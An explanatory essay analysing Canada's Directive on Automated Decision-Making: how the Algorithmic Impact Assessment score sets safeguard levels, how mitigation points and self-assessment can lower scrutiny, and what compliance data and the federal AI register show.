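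The April 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* makes the assistant deputy minister in charge of the program responsible for the assessment, unless the department's head names somebody else. The person who answers for the risk score is therefore usually the one whose program wants the system. The 2025 amendments aimed to strengthen senior officials' accountability. A draft of them, the secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), would require the same official to approve the assessment, keep a record of complaints and of cases where staff overrode the system, and send the secretariat a summary before launch. The secretariat maintains the questionnaire and oversees compliance, but it does not approve each assessment.

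### How the score works

The questionnaire has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, meaning what the department has done to manage the risk.

| Area | Questions | Maximum score |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| **Raw impact score** | **65** | **169** |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 |
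| Other mitigation | 37 | 67 |
| **Mitigation score** | **41** | **77** |

If R is the raw impact score and M the mitigation score, the current score S is

S = R if M is below 80% of 77
S = 0.85R if M is 80% of 77 or more

A department needs 62 mitigation points to earn the 15% deduction, since 80% of 77 is 61.6. S as a percentage of 169 gives the impact level, which determines the safeguards. The safeguards below come from the 2023 text, but the current rules still require stricter peer review and more human involvement at higher levels.

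| Level | Score | Who approves operation | Staff training | Must a human make the final decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Nobody specified | None | No |
| II | 26–50% | Nobody specified | Documentation | No |
| III | 51–75% | The department's head | Documentation and courses | Yes |
| IV | 76–100% | The Treasury Board | Documentation, recurring courses and proof of completion | Yes |

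Suppose a department builds a tool that recommends whether to approve benefit claims, and its raw score is 90. That is 53% of 169, which puts the tool at Level III. The department has 62 mitigation points, so it deducts 13.5 from the raw score. The result, 76.5, is 45% of 169, and the tool drops to Level II. Under the 2023 text, the department no longer needs

- approval from its head;
- a human to make the final decision on each claim;
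- training courses for the staff who use the tool;
- published documentation of how the tool works, beyond a plain notice to claimants.

An outside expert must still review the tool. With one fewer mitigation point, 61, it would have stayed at Level III, and a person would have had to decide each claim.

Lighter controls for a well-managed system are reasonable in principle, but the measures that earn a department points may have little to do with the safeguards it is then allowed to drop. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) lists mitigation sections on consultation, data quality, procedural fairness and privacy. A department could earn many of its points by protecting claimants' data well, and then use the system to refuse claims without a human decision.

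The deduction also matters most for the riskiest systems. It moves a system from Level II to Level I only if the raw score is between 26% and about 29% of the maximum, but from Level IV to Level III if the score is between 76% and about 88%. Under the 2023 text, a system that drops from Level IV to Level III needs approval from the department's own head instead of the Treasury Board, whose approval is the only central decision to approve or reject an individual system.

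Adding up the points also gives too low a score to technically simple systems that do serious harm, such as Robodebt. The decision and impact sections together carry 60 of the 169 points, barely more than the data section alone. No real system is this lopsided, but one with the worst possible answers about its effects on people, and no points anywhere else, would score 36% and land in Level II.

### Where the department has to judge

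Departments answer some questions with facts that a colleague could check, such as who developed the system and whether it uses personal information. In the impact section, they must predict how the system will affect people's rights, health and finances, how long the effects will last, and how easily the department can reverse them. A benefits office might call a wrongful refusal reversible because the claimant can appeal, but a claimant who lost their home while waiting for the appeal would disagree.

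If a department doesn't know an answer, the secretariat tells it to choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit, but for risk questions it treats an unknown risk as a low one. In the example, unknown answers worth six points would cut the raw score from 90 to 84, just under 50%, and the tool would be rated Level II without any deduction. Departments that buy from vendors who explain little about their products benefit most from this instruction, because they have the most unknown answers.

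A machine learning system for Employment Insurance, Canada's unemployment benefit, identifies cases where recalculating a claim would change nothing. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for this system gives it a low raw score of 30 and places it at Level I, which doesn't require the department to notify claimants. The department says that officers will recalculate a claim if the client asks about the file. But without notice, a client whose claim the system has wrongly passed over has little reason to ask. Level I may still be right if such mistakes are rare and small. An outside reviewer could have checked that, but Level I doesn't require peer review.

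### How many assessments departments have published

Departments had published 18 assessments by April 2024, according to Western News (2024), and 22 by that August, according to the World Privacy Forum (2024), a privacy research group. Nearly half came from the immigration department, the group reports in *AI Governance on the Ground*.

In November 2025 the government published its first AI register, which covers more than 400 systems at 42 institutions (Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government*, 2025). Das, Tessono and colleagues analysed all 409 entries in *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026) and found that few mentioned a completed assessment.

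The 22 assessments equal 5% of the 409 systems in the register, but this is not a compliance rate. The assessment count is 15 months older than the register. The register includes early research, which the directive doesn't cover, and 44% of its systems were still in development. It also includes systems at exempt institutions, such as the Canada Revenue Agency. The directive also covers some non-AI systems, which may not be in the register.

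The compliance rate changes greatly with the denominator. About 160 of the registered systems were in production, and about 88 used personal information. If the directive covered exactly those 88, the 22 assessments would mean 25% compliance. If it covered only 30 systems, compliance would be 73%. The secretariat could settle the matter by stating in every register entry whether the directive applies, and including either a link to the assessment or the reason there isn't one.

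Other evidence also points to poor compliance. Das and colleagues cite a count by Western University researchers, who found public assessments for only 4% of 303 automated government tools, or about 12. That list may also include tools the directive doesn't cover. ArriveCAN, the app travellers used to submit their details at the border during the pandemic, is a clearer case. A witness told a parliamentary committee that the app's only available assessment came a year and a half after launch, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. By then the assessment could no longer influence the decision to use the app.

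A department that ignores the directive may face few consequences. The directive allows the Treasury Board to impose any measure available under Canada's financial administration law, but Mabkhout, in a legal article on the directive, notes that instruments of this kind are not truly legally binding.

### What the register leaves out

Das and colleagues found that 86% of the registered systems were for government employees. A tool that only officers see can still affect what happens to a traveller or claimant. The border agency's Fuzzy Search, for instance, draws on 28 collections of personal information to flag high-risk travellers and goods, but the register contains almost nothing about how officers check its flags. The scope guide lists fuzzy matching presented to an officer as an example of a covered use, although an older or national security system could be exempt.

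The entries also vary in detail. About a quarter did not specify what data the system used, few described staff training, and many did not mention possible errors. Chinook, a tool that the immigration department has used to process visa and permit applications, does not appear by name. Das and colleagues say it may be listed under another name, but people who know it as Chinook would not find it.

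They read these gaps as a sign that the register presents AI as reliable office equipment and hides the human judgment around it. The way the register was compiled suggests a less deliberate cause. According to *Progress on AI in government*, the Government of Canada assembled this early version from existing material, such as access-to-information requests and answers to parliamentary questions, that wasn't written to describe staff training. As with the blanks in the American inventories, a missing description doesn't prove that no training took place. A second version is due by the end of 2026, and the government's *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment* promises details of data, quality assurance, bias and accountability.

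### What the government's reviews changed

The government has reviewed the directive four times. In the third review, policy staff found that the directive did not make clear when departments had to finish a peer review or publish an assessment, and that it left out decisions about federal employees, according to a consultation document from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat (2023). Their *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* states that it does not represent the government's official view.

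The April 2023 amendments widened the scope and required departments to publish the peer review, or a summary of it, before the system goes live. Outside groups had also asked for a public register of automated decision systems, in a consultation summarized by the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat. The AI register that followed more than two years later covers a different set of systems, so nobody can use it to measure compliance.

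### Departments that grade themselves

When departments had submitted only one assessment, Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* reported critics' doubts about the questionnaire's format and about how open its score was to interpretation. The department that wants a system answers the questions, and its answers determine how much scrutiny the system gets.

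Defenders can point to three limits on a department's freedom in answering. The questions are fixed, so the department can't avoid reversibility or give it less weight. It also has to publish its answers, and a false statement about personal data is easier to expose than a vague claim that a system is low-risk. Finally, systems at Level II or above need a peer review, as the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* explains.

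Peer review is the weakest of the three. Departments commission their own reviews (Government of Canada, 2025), so they have some of the influence over reviewers that cloud providers have over the assessors they pay under FedRAMP. The 2023 text called for experts to review the system but didn't mention the questionnaire, so a reviewer might never have seen the score. The 2024 draft added the assessment and its supporting documents to the review. That would help at Level II and above, but a department that wrongly scores a system at Level I would still avoid the reviewer who might have caught the error. Reviewing a random sample of Level I assessments would close this gap at little cost.

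Publication is a stronger check because outsiders can use the published answers to challenge a score, such as the one for Employment Insurance. But it works only when a department publishes an assessment, so it does not cover systems that a department has quietly judged to be out of scope.

### Consistent decisions or similar forms

Two departments that give the same answers to the questionnaire always get the same impact level. The scoring is a fixed rule, but many of the questions require departments to apply a standard, so similar systems may get different levels if departments answer differently.

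The common format helps when a department's errors are as likely to be too high as too low, because most of them cancel out. Suppose, with invented figures, that a department has an even chance of being one point off on each of the 36 questions about impact and data. If its errors go both ways equally, the total is typically wrong by about four points, less than 3% of the scale. If every error is too low because the department wants the system, the total is 18 points too low on average, or about 11%. That would move a system at 59% to below 50%, and so from Level III to Level II.

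A common questionnaire makes decisions more consistent when departments are merely careless or inexperienced. It does much less to correct for bias when a department wants to use the system, and a score based on lenient answers looks as precise as one based on careful answers. The questionnaire is still better than a one-sentence determination because critics can see which answers produced the score.

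Canada could measure how consistent departments are by comparing their assessments of shared systems. Under the scope guide, giving a system to another department for a different service is a change that calls for an assessment. The two departments may reasonably give different answers about the decision and its impact, because they serve different people. But their answers about the algorithm should match, and if they don't, at least one department has answered incorrectly.
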